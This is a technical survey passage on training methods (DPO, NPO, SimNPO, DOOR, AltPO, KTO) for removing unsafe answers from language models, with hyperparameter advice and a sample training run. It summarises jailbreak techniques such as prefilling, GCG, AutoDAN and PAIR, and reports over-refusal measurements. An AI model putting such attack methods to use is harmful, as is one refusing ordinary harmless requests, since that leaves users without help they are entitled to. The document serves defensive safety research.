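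Adding an ordinary prediction loss on the preferred answer prevented the drop. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further. DPO also worked well on pairs that other models had written and people had labelled. The experiment therefore mainly shows the risk of using pairs whose answers are too alike. A developer who always pairs a refusal with a harmful answer avoids the worst case, although the refusal's probability can still fall.

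Later work has tried to remove the effect by changing the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term by an adjustable factor, which raises the preferred answer's probability compared with plain DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for a wider family of losses that resist the effect by design.

The problem has not gone away in safety training. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained open models from eight families on a standard dataset of safety preferences. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that also uses labels for whether each answer is safe, were among the best at resisting harmful prompts, but they increased over-refusal and made ordinary answers worse. In Gemma-2, both also caused a pronounced fall in the preferred answers' probability. The paper's own loss adds a pull towards the reference model:

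L = −log σ(log p₊ − log p₋ + τ) + β × [log cosh(½ log r₊) + log cosh(½ log r₋)]

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, r₊ and r₋ are their ratios to the reference model's probabilities, and τ is a margin, which Cherednichenko and Klypa set to 1. The function cosh has its minimum at zero, so each term in the square brackets is zero when an answer's probability hasn't changed and grows if the probability rises or falls. In these experiments the loss came close to DPO's safety without the over-refusal. But they tuned their own method's settings and ran the others at published defaults, so the comparison probably favours their method.

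An extra prediction loss on the preferred answer is simpler. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall was largely absent in its DPO runs, which included this term, but it did not test whether the fall would appear without it. It also cites Li (2026), which found that none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. A developer would do well to try contrasting pairs and the extra term before adopting a newer variant.

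### Refusal training and NPO in one loss

DPO uses a single loss to raise the probability of the refusal and lower that of the harmful answer. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) give each goal its own loss. They derive this method, called DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal), from an analysis of DPO's gradient.

Let r_s and r_h be the probability ratios of the safe and the harmful answer to the reference model. If each answer is a single token, a DPO step raises the safe answer's score and lowers the harmful answer's score in proportion to the same weight:

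w = r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

The weight starts at ½ and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, whichever answer has moved. In the worked example, it had fallen to 0.011. DPO therefore stops training the model to refuse once the harmful answer's probability has fallen far enough, even if the refusal is still improbable. DPO also does not directly push the scores of other answers up or down. Because answers share most of the network, a training step may still raise some of those scores and make the refusal less probable.

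DOOR minimises

L_DOOR = −log p(refusal | prompt + opening of a harmful answer) + (2/β) log(1 + r_h^β)

averaged over the training examples. The second term is the NPO loss. The first is refusal training, and its weight doesn't depend on how far the harmful answer has fallen. Its push on the refusal's score is 1 minus the refusal's own probability, so it fades only as the refusal becomes nearly certain.

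Zhao and colleagues also point to a term in DOOR's gradient that lowers the scores of all answers in proportion to their current probabilities, which they expect to help with unfamiliar attacks. However, their derivation omits constant factors. With NPO's factor of 2 restored, this term is zero at the start of training and grows as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Apart from the effect of the harmful openings, DOOR's first step therefore moves the scores in the same direction as DPO's, and the methods diverge later.

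The harmful openings are a defence against prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. A model that would refuse the request alone may comply when its answer already starts that way. During training, Zhao and colleagues append to the prompt a random number of tokens from the start of a harmful answer, and keep the refusal as the target. For example, after a request for help with breaking into a car and the opening "First, find a", the model learns to continue with something like "I can't help with that".

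Both this and the NPO term need harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues obtained them by fine-tuning a copy of the model on 110 harmful examples until it complied with harmful requests. They then paired the copy's answers with refusals from the original model and checked each pair by hand. The only other term was a retain loss on 400 harmless examples, which had four times the weight of the safety losses.

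A further version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that turn an answer into a refusal. It multiplies the loss on each token of the refusal by

(p* / p_ref)^(1/τ)

where p* is the token's probability under a model already trained for safety, p_ref is its probability under the reference model, and τ is 5. If the safer model gives "cannot" 32 times the reference model's probability, its weight is 2. A token with the same probability in both models has a weight of 1. In practice, the safer model is one trained with DPO, which can identify the important words even if it is a poor end product.

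Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. Apart from prefilling, they used two automated searches for prompts that break through refusals, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG adds an optimised string to the request, and AutoDAN tries to keep its text readable. A fourth test used conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. Their refusal-training baseline also used harmful openings, so its comparison with DOOR isolates the effect of adding NPO. These are the attack success rates for Llama, in per cent:

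| Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Tampering attack resistance | 53.6 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 51.1 |

Most of the protection against prefilling came from refusal training on harmful openings, and NPO added little. NPO made more difference against the automated searches, where it cut the remaining successes by about a third. The drop on GCG was similar for Gemma, from 15.6 to 10.6 per cent. The multi-turn results are weak evidence for NPO, because DOOR's advantage over refusal training on Llama amounts to two of the 94 conversations, and on Gemma DOOR did slightly worse.

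Representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal representations to block harmful output, beat DOOR on three of the four attacks. Part of that lead may come from its training data, which resembled HarmBench, the source of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts. The training data can't easily explain the multi-turn result, because those conversations came from SORRY-Bench, which supplied some of DOOR's training prompts. Tampering attack resistance did poorly against prompts, but it is meant to stop fine-tuning from removing safeguards, so these results are weak evidence of how well it does that.

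The experiments also support the analysis of DPO. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did, even though its training pairs contrasted refusals with harmful answers. It was closer in its vulnerability to prefilling to a model trained with NPO alone than to the refusal-trained model. DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, whereas refusal training on harmful openings affected later tokens more evenly.

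Safety gains came with some over-refusal. On XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, Llama's refusal rate rose from 40.9 per cent to 45.6 with DPO and 44.0 with W-DOOR, but stayed at about 41 with DOOR. In Gemma, DPO also cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, from 53.6 to 47.8 per cent, while DOOR cut it to 50.4. DOOR, the unweighted version, may suit a developer who worries more about lost usefulness than about the last few successful attacks.

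### SimNPO: dropping the reference model

A developer with only bad examples can't use DOOR, but can still choose between versions of NPO. Fan and colleagues criticise NPO for spending too much of training on easy answers, and give answer length as one example. When they used NPO to forget 5 per cent of TOFU, its forgetting score was 0.81 on the half of the data with longer answers and only 0.58 on the half with shorter ones.

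Their alternative, SimNPO, uses an answer's average token probability in place of its ratio to the reference model. Let |y| be the number of tokens in the answer y, and let

q = p(y | x)^(1/|y|)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "You are hopeless", which has three tokens and a probability of 0.1, q is about 0.46. With an optional margin set to zero, as Fan and colleagues usually set it, the loss can be written as

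L_SimNPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + q^β)

which is the NPO loss with q in place of r. The gradient is again that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

[2q^β / (1 + q^β)] × 1/|y|

SimNPO's weight depends on how likely the answer is now, whereas NPO's starts at 1 for every answer. An answer that was improbable before training therefore gets a smaller update from the first step in SimNPO. Dividing by the answer's length, |y|, keeps long answers, whose gradients add up over many tokens, from dominating training. As β approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length, so a very small β removes most of the protection, as it does in NPO.

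On the 5 per cent TOFU task, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forgetting and 0.58 for model utility, while NPO scored 0.79 and 0.57. The forgetting scores are p-values, both far above 0.05, so the gap between them does not show that SimNPO came closer to the retrained model than NPO did.

The utility scores also do not reflect a serious loss on questions about authors the model should have remembered. Overlap with the correct answers to these questions fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO.

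SimNPO's advantage over NPO was clearer on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. Both methods stopped the model from reproducing the forgotten books word for word. Its score on questions about material it should have kept fell from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO and to 23.7 with NPO.

These tests measure forgetting of text and facts, so SimNPO's benefit for unsafe behaviour is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is reasonable if the forget set mixes one-line insults with pages of dangerous instructions, because answer length would otherwise influence how much training each receives. SimNPO still does not train the model to give a replacement answer.

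### AltPO: a better answer to prefer

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, return to DPO but change the preferred answer. They attribute the instability of DPO with "I don't know" to the answer itself, which is the same for every question and very different from what the model would otherwise write. Making that answer likely takes large changes to the weights. Their method, AltPO, uses plausible alternatives to the original answer as the preferred answers. For example, if the original answer says that an invented author wrote historical fiction, an alternative might say romance.

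The model being trained writes the alternatives itself, following an instruction to change the facts. The loss is

L_AltPO = average over alternatives of L_DPO(alternative preferred, original rejected) + w × L_retain

where w sets the weight of an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Mekala and colleagues used five alternatives per question, partly so that the model would not become confident in any single false answer. Alternatives from a base model that had never seen the authors worked about as well.

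On the 10 per cent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B-chat, AltPO scored 0.74 for forgetting, NPO 0.68, and DPO with "I don't know" 0.37. All three pass the 0.05 threshold. The methods differed more in how they answered the forgotten questions. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was sensible and consistent with its question, and AltPO scored 0.86 and NPO 0.20. NPO scored 0.52 in a second table in the paper, on what appears to be the same test, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but AltPO scored much higher in both tables.

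Mekala and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Training only on the alternatives, without the rejected answer, produced sensible answers but almost no forgetting, with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. Replacing DPO with a prediction loss on the alternatives and gradient ascent on the original answers lowered the forgetting score to 0.14 and the answer-quality score to 0.49. The forgetting score was 0.06 with one alternative, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten.

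The failure of training on alternatives alone suggests that training a model on good replacement answers leaves much of its original preference in place. It doesn't show that refusal training fails to stop unsafe behaviour, because a model can pass a safety test by refusing even if the probabilities that TOFU compares haven't changed.

AltPO suits the rude cookery assistant because "You probably opened the oven too early" is both a plausible alternative to "You are hopeless" and the answer the developer wants. Dangerous requests are harder to handle, because made-up instructions may themselves be harmful. A refusal written for the particular prompt would keep some of the method's advantage, but Mekala and colleagues tested AltPO only on factual questions.

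Razin and colleagues found that DPO is most likely to lower the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers when the two are similar. This may also be a problem for AltPO, whose alternatives are deliberately similar to the rejected answers. On TOFU this does little damage, because the lost probability can go to a third invented fact. But a small change to a harmful answer may produce another harmful answer.

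### Learning without pairs

Developers often have ratings of single answers and no matched pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on answers that carry only a label, desirable or undesirable. In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), slightly rearranged, an undesirable answer contributes

λ × σ(β(log r − z))

to the loss, where λ is a weight that the developer chooses and z is a baseline based on how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. A desirable answer contributes the mirror image. The curve is flat at both ends, so the push is weak for answers far from the baseline in either direction. KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90 per cent fewer desirable examples. That makes it attractive for a product with thumbs-up and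 thumbs-down buttons, but the experiments measured the general quality of answers and not the removal of a particular behaviour.

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that many of the desirable answers in existing safety data are themselves toxic, so their method, distributional dispreference optimisation, uses human labels only for bad answers. They reject a loss that equals the NPO loss up to a constant factor, because they expect it to ruin the model. Instead of a preferred answer, they use an average over several answers that the model generates during training, which pulls the model towards its own usual output while it moves away from the bad answer. Some of the generated answers may be harmful, but averaging weakens the influence of any one of them. In their experiments, the method's answers were less harmful than those of competing methods, including DPO and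 gradient ascent, and of comparable quality.

### A table of choices

The last column is a judgement based on these experiments. For SimNPO, AltPO and KTO, it rests on the assumption that results from other tasks also apply to unsafe behaviour.

| Loss | Data needed | What the model says instead | Known failure | Best case for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Harmful prompts with refusals | The refusal | Little protection against multi-turn attacks; no direct push against the harmful answer | Refusals are easy to write and no harmful answers are available |
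| DPO with a refusal preferred | A refusal and a harmful answer for each prompt | Usually the refusal | The refusal can become less likely, above all when the paired answers are alike | Clearly contrasting pairs, with an added prediction loss on the refusal |
| NPO | Harmful answers and a retain set | Whatever was already likely | Nonsense, or a different unsafe answer | Only bad examples are available |
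| SimNPO | As for NPO, without a reference model | As for NPO | Forgets much of the closely related material it should keep | Only bad examples, of very different lengths |
| AltPO | Unwanted answers, several alternatives to each, and a retain set | A plausible answer of the same kind | Invented facts | A harmless answer of the same kind exists, as with insults |
| DOOR | Refusals, harmful answers and a retain set | The refusal, even after a harmful opening | Little gain against multi-turn attacks | Users can write the start of the model's answer |
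| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Answers like those labelled good | Weak push on answers far from the baseline | Plenty of user ratings but no pairs |
| Distributional dispreference optimisation | Harmful answers, plus answers that the model generates | Something close to its usual output | The generated answers may be harmful too | The available good answers are unreliable |

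## Assembling the training data and settings

In *Bridging the Gap Between Preference Alignment and Machine Unlearning*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions with answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and then used NPO to unlearn some of the unsafe answers. NPO had almost no effect. By one of their measures, the attack success rate fell from 54.4 to 54.3 per cent. They had used the originally published settings for their baselines. The failure could come from the examples, the settings or both, and a developer has to get both right before the choice of loss makes any difference.

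### Where the unsafe answers come from

NPO can only lower the probability of text that someone supplies, so its forget set needs unsafe answers as well as harmful questions. *SafeLLM* (2025), which presents a different unlearning method, takes its training data from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful queries. To use such a list with NPO, a developer must obtain an unsafe answer to each query, and a model with some safety training will refuse to write most of these answers.

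Human-labelled datasets include answers, but usually from other models. NPO's weight starts at 1 for every answer, however unlikely the model was to give it, so some of the training goes into suppressing text that the model would never have produced. These datasets also consist mostly of plain questions, so training on them can leave a model open to jailbreak prompts, which are wordings designed to get past its refusals. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) ran gradient ascent, not NPO, on 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF while training four small open models on medical questions. The attack success rate fell to zero on plain harmful questions, but was between 21 and 42 per cent when the same kinds of question were wrapped in jailbreak prompts. DPO on 40,000 pairs did better on all four models, but more than a quarter of the attacks on the largest still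 succeeded.

The alternative is to generate the unsafe answers. Zhao and colleagues took them from a jailbroken copy of the model they were training, which keeps the wording close to the model's own. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, used a separate, uncensored model. They sampled 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, generated an unsafe answer and a refusal for each, checked them by hand and added 1,000 harmless conversations. Their loss has an NPO term, a refusal term and a retain term. On 100 other HarmBench requests, training with this loss cut the success rate of ten hand-written jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B from 67.8 to 0.8 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Refusal training on the same data reduced it only to 54.3 per cent.

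So 100 examples did more here than 40,000 did for Sasaki and colleagues. The experiments used different losses, models and attacks, so they don't show that smaller sets are better, but they suggest that quantity is not the main problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the result to similarities among harmful answers. Different jailbreaks of one request lead to much the same answer, while answers to different requests share steps and stock phrases and have similar internal representations in the model. Lowering the probability of a few harmful answers therefore lowers the probability of many others. The refusal term is also necessary, because without it both of their models answered harmful requests with repeated nonsense.

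The method also failed where this explanation predicts it should. Two sets of instructions for the same dangerous device share most of their steps, but two articles denying the same atrocity may share no arguments. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and requests of the second kind were prominent among its successes. A wider test on 16 categories of risk found two more gaps: implicit harm, such as sorting job applicants in a way that favours one nationality, and requests whose harmfulness depends on the user's purpose or the developer's policy. A forget set needs its own examples of these, because examples about theft are unlikely to cover them.

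Sasaki and colleagues' method requires no list of harms. It lowers the probability of whatever text the model itself generates, while ordinary training preserves one chosen field, such as medicine. Jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.3 per cent of the time on the medical models. But the model loses most of what lies outside the chosen field, which rules the method out for a general assistant.

### Selecting and weighting the examples

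An unsafe answer can contain a good deal of useful text. "Your cake sank because you opened the oven too early, you hopeless fool" is mostly sound advice, and NPO on the whole sentence makes the advice less likely along with the insult. Feng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effect of unlearning one example by gradient ascent, with a penalty on how far the weights move:

change in reward ≈ −(ω/2) × (gradient of the expected reward) · (gradient of log p(y | x))

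Here ω is the weight on the example, and the reward measures how well the model's answers match human preferences. The dot product is negative if making the answer more likely would lower the reward, and in that case unlearning helps. Unlearning does harm if making the answer more likely would raise the reward, even though the answer is labelled "unsafe".

They checked this by unlearning 150 groups of 32 unsafe answers, one group at a time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, unlearning a group mostly improved the reward if more than about 60 per cent of its tokens were low-reward, meaning they scored below the dataset's average, and mostly reduced it otherwise.

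The Unlearning to Align method uses the reward to choose and weight examples. Adding it to NPO raised the average reward of Llama-2-7B-Chat from −5.96 to −3.65, but the attack success rate fell only from 54.3 to 52.5 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the reward rose from −3.77 to −0.21 and the attack success rate remained at 90 per cent. Since the method picks examples to raise the reward, the attack success rates are the better test, and they are discouraging. The finding about mixed answers is still useful, but a developer can act on it more easily by cutting each answer down to its unsafe part.

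Two other studies suggest that a forget set can be smaller than expected. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared full forget sets with random subsets, mainly on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25 per cent. NPO on the full biology forget set cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 64.7 to 25.9 per cent. With a random 5 per cent of that set, the score fell to 27.5 per cent, and the model kept slightly more of its general knowledge. Three more elaborate ways of choosing the subset gave little or no improvement over random selection.

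Small sets needed longer training: with representation misdirection (RMU), a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful inputs, 1 per cent of the data took more than 70 passes to match one pass through the full set. Using a small set saves the work of collecting examples but not necessarily computing time, and Pal and colleagues found signs that it may also make the result easier to undo by later fine-tuning. They suspect that small sets suffice because of strong correlations within the forget sets. Training RMU only on keywords from the documents achieved most of the forgetting, which suggests that the task is easy. Unsafe requests to a public chatbot are more varied than papers on one branch of biology, so a small set may not work as well for them.

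Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found in *UPCORE* that unlearning did more damage when the model's internal states varied widely across the forget set, so they discarded the 10 per cent of examples with the most unusual states. With NPO on factual questions, this improved a combined score for forgetting and general ability from 0.199 to 0.248, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 0.186. The model still largely forgot the discarded facts, with the overlap between its answers and the correct ones falling from 1.00 to 0.23.

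This advice is risky for unsafe behaviour. An outlier among harmful requests may be the only example of a rare kind of harm, whereas an outlier among factual questions on one topic is probably just an odd question. The failures Zhang, Yang and colleagues found came from harms unlike the training examples. It seems better to drop near-duplicates and keep the unusual cases, unless a test shows that the model also stops giving the answers left out of the training data.

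### The retain set and its weight

The retain set can enter the loss in two ways. The ordinary retain loss, −log p(y | x), trains the model to give the answers in the set. It acts from the first step and pulls the model towards the style and quality of those answers, even if they are worse than its own. A drift penalty, like the Kullback–Leibler term in Yao and colleagues' recipe, instead penalises divergence from a reference model. The two models are identical at the first step, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero until the forget loss changes the new model.

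Yao and colleagues got better results from the penalty, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues got their best result on TOFU's 10 per cent task from the ordinary loss. But TOFU tests the model on the same facts that are in the retain set, which favours training on them directly, whereas a developer's retain set is a tiny sample of what the model should still be able to do.

The choice matters less if the reference model writes the retain answers. The ordinary loss then also penalises drift, because the average of −log p(y | x) over answers drawn from the reference model equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models plus a constant. Some evidence also supports using a model's own answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, models trained on fresh answers of their own scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, than models trained on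 stale ones. The differences are small, and the margins of error overlap or just touch.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried retain loss weights from 0 to 5 on the 10 per cent task. Utility rose throughout. To their surprise, the forgetting score also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, though it was lower again at 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, which would produce fluent wrong answers, and these score well on TOFU. Gibberish counts as safe in an attack success rate, so a developer should not expect a higher retain weight to lower the rate.

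The best weight for the retain loss also depends on how much the model has to forget. With NPO's weight fixed at 1, they gave the retain loss a weight of 5 to forget 50 per cent of TOFU and 12 to forget 90 per cent. The larger task therefore required a weight that had hurt forgetting in the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues used a weight of 4 in safety training, just below this range.

These ratios only make sense if the code combines per-token losses in the same way for each term. NPO's gradient is a sum over all the tokens of an answer, but many programs average the ordinary loss over tokens. With 100-token answers, a nominal weight of 2 on an averaged retain loss can be equivalent to a weight of 0.02 on a summed loss.

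### Why β depends on the length of the answers

Published values of β vary a hundredfold. Wang, Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for NPO on TOFU, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues used the same value there for DPO and KTO. For NPO on two artificial classification tasks, their search for the best value picked 1 and 10. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 on harmful answers. (The β of 0.5 in Feng and colleagues' settings is something else, a control on how many examples their method selects.)

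None of these values carries over to answers of a different length, because NPO compares the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens and training has lowered their log-probabilities by d on average. Then log r is −nd, and NPO's weight is

2 / (1 + e^(βnd))

The weight has halved when βnd reaches log 3, or about 1.1. The table shows how much less likely the average token is at that point.

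| Length of answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 97 per cent | 52 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 30 tokens | 31 per cent | 7 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 300 tokens | 4 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

A developer has to divide β by ten to get the same behaviour per token from answers ten times as long. A per-token average also doesn't show which tokens changed. At β = 0.5 the weight halves once the whole answer is nine times less likely, and a model can reach that point by lowering the probability of only the first word or two. The rest of the answer may stay as likely as before if someone supplies the opening. Length also has an opposite effect, which Fan and colleagues observed, because long answers produce larger gradients. The simplest precaution is to make the answers similar in length.

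Zhang, Yang and colleagues show how much β can affect safety, though their result is for DPO, not NPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, using a small β instead of a large one cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on new requests from 24.1 to 0.2 per cent, but raised the refusal rate on harmless questions from 8.8 to 35.6 per cent.

### Learning rate, steps and low-rank training

The learning rate determines how far each step moves the model's weights. NPO scales down its updates as the model unlearns, but the scaling only changes between steps, so a large step can move the model well past the point where the updates should have become small. Even so, NPO can use larger steps than gradient ascent. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' artificial tasks, the chosen rate for NPO was 10 times that for gradient ascent in one case and 500 times in the other. A rate tuned for gradient ascent may be too low for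 NPO to have any effect.

For language models, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and ten passes through the data, as did Zhao and colleagues. But the first group processed 32 examples per step and the second 2, so the second group's setup takes 16 times as many steps to pass through the same amount of data. Comparing steps is therefore more informative than comparing passes. At 32 examples per step, ten passes through the 400 questions of the 10 per cent TOFU task take only about 125 steps.

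The settings also affect one another. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients, so training depends on the balance between the loss terms and hardly at all on their overall scale. Raising either β or the retain weight shifts that balance towards retention, so changing both at once makes it hard to tell which one helped.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources than full training. It freezes the original weights and trains only two much thinner matrices for each chosen weight matrix, whose product is added to that matrix. This suits NPO because switching off the addition restores the reference model, so no second copy is needed in memory. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, so the rates above do not apply. Patil and colleagues used LoRA, and gradient ascent scored 0.343 on their combined measure while NPO scored 0.199. LoRA may not be the cause, since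 they were also removing one-word facts, but a developer who uses it should compare NPO with gradient ascent before assuming that NPO is better.

### An illustrative run

The specification below is for a chat model of about 8 billion parameters. It is an untested illustration based on the studies above, and its round numbers are starting points for a few short trial runs. The examples are text, although a vision-language model might also need images.

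| Item | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 500 harmful prompts, 50 for each of ten kinds of harm, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal | Variety matters more than quantity |
| Unsafe answers | Written by a jailbroken copy of the model, checked by hand, cut to about 100 tokens of unsafe text | Familiar wording, and one β suits them all |
| Retain set | 2,000 harmless prompts with the original model's answers, 500 of them on subjects close to the harmful ones | Limits drift and needless refusals |
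| Test prompts | 300 harmful, including 100 from kinds of harm outside the forget set, and 300 harmless | Shows whether the effect spreads |
| Loss weights | NPO 1, refusal 1, retain 2, all averaged per token | Makes the ratio meaningful |
| β | 0.1 | The weight halves when the average token is about 10 per cent less likely |
| Optimiser | AdamW on all weights, with a learning rate that rises to 0.00001 over the first pass and then declines | Follows Zhang, Lin and colleagues |
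| Duration | At most three passes, with 16 forget and 32 retain examples per step, or about 95 steps | Most of the gain comes early |

The limit of three passes comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tracked their models over ten passes. The models gained most of their resistance to attack in the first pass, and most methods reached their best balance between safety and general ability within three. General ability dipped in the first pass and then recovered, so a small early dip is not a reason to stop. Needless refusals often kept falling through the tenth pass, which could justify a longer run if they are the main problem.

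Every ten steps, the developer saves a copy of the model and plots five curves:

- the attack success rate on the test prompts, which should fall for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm;
- the average of log r on the forget set, which should fall quickly and then flatten;
- the log-probability of the refusals, which should rise;
- the prediction loss on the harmless test prompts, which should stay nearly level;
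- the share of answers that contain repeated or meaningless text, which should stay near zero.

The second curve shows whether NPO is slowing the model's divergence from the original. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the forget set, grew rapidly under gradient ascent but grew slowly under NPO and settled at a moderate level. If log r keeps falling in a straight line, the run is behaving like gradient ascent, and β is too small or the learning rate is too high.

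The run has succeeded when the attack success rate has stayed level for three checks at a value the developer can accept. The developer should stop it early if repeated text appears in more than 1 or 2 per cent of answers, if the refusals become less likely at two checks in a row, or if the loss on harmless prompts is still rising after the first pass. The developer then goes back to the last good copy and changes one setting. If nothing has changed after a full pass, the developer should raise the learning rate first. If the model no longer produces the kinds of harm covered by the forget set but still produces others, new settings are unlikely to help, and the developer needs to add examples of those other kinds to the set.

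## Checking that unsafe answers are gone and useful ones remain

An attack success rate of zero means only that a judge found no unsafe answers. The model may have learned to refuse, or it may have lost the ability to write sentences. Suppose someone sends a vision-language model a photograph of a parked car and asks how to break into it. The reply may be

- unsafe, such as working instructions;
- a refusal, such as "I can't help with that";
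- irrelevant, such as a description of the car's colour;
- broken, such as one word repeated fifty times.

These four shares add up to 100 per cent, and the attack success rate (ASR) covers only the unsafe answers. Two other measures use harmless prompts. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and researchers usually measure it on requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. General ability is the model's performance on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

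The judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If α is the true share of unsafe answers, the reported figure is on average

reported ASR = α × (share of unsafe answers that the judge catches) + (1 − α) × (share of safe answers that it wrongly flags)

A measured attack success rate (ASR) can differ a good deal from the true rate, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows for judges of varying accuracy. A judge that wrongly flags 3 per cent of safe answers would give a perfectly safe model an ASR of 3 per cent, so small differences near zero mean little. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that a judge can rank two attacks in the wrong order if it makes more mistakes on the answers to one of them. The same could happen with two training methods if one produces stock refusals and the other rambling replies, because stock refusals are easier to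 classify.

### How gradient ascent earns a perfect score

*SAFEERASER* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for removing unsafe answers from vision-language models. It has 2,400 harmful images in six categories, including weapons, hate speech and invasions of privacy, and 600 harmless ones. The forget set pairs the harmful images with questions and harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, to those questions. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 to unlearn these answers, using several methods, and had GPT-4o judge the results. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the ASR and refusal columns use harmful questions from outside the training data.

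| Method | ASR, per cent | Refusals, per cent | Usefulness, 0–100 | General benchmarks, average | Harmless questions failed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5 | 10.4 | – | 64.4 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 26.1 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent with a drift penalty | 1.2 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 37.7 | 100 |
| "PO" | 0.1 | 100 | 85.4 | 63.7 | 100 |

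Gradient ascent has the best ASR in the table, but its usefulness score is zero. GPT-4o produced that score by comparing the trained model's answers to harmless questions with the original model's answers.

Gradient ascent is a weak baseline for "PO" because it has no retain set and "PO" does. Gradient difference also has one, and its usefulness score is nearly the same as that of "PO" (85.0 against 85.4). But the model's average on general benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 26.1 after gradient difference, and its score on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 67.8 to zero. Guessing would score well above zero, so the model had probably stopped producing recognisable choices. The published averages don't match the separate benchmark scores, and averaging all eight gives a larger fall, from 59.1 to 14.3. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this damage because it uses the retain set, which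 contains the kind of question that gradient difference trains the model to answer.

"PO" stands for preference optimisation, but the formula in the paper's appendix matches the *TOFU* baseline of the same name, which is refusal training with a retain set. The good results for "PO" are therefore evidence for refusal training, but they are not direct evidence about DPO or NPO.

The last column of the table comes from a test that pairs forget-set questions with harmless images. A question such as "How do I make this object?" is dangerous next to a picture of a bomb but ordinary next to a picture of a chair. Every trained model in the table failed on every one of these harmless pairs. Chen, Deng and colleagues call the measure the "safe answer refusal rate", but they told the judge to count meaningless text as well as refusals. Gradient ascent's failures were probably nonsense, since that model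 never refused even harmful questions, while those of "PO" were probably refusals. Either way, the models seem to have learned to react to the wording of the question and ignore the picture.

### Prompt decoupling and its cost

The remedy that Chen, Deng and colleagues propose, called prompt decoupling, is to train on such pairs. They combine the forget-set questions with harmless images, take the original model's answers as targets, and add an ordinary prediction loss. With gradient difference, the total becomes

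L = −a × L(forget set) + b × L(retain set) + c × L(decoupling set)

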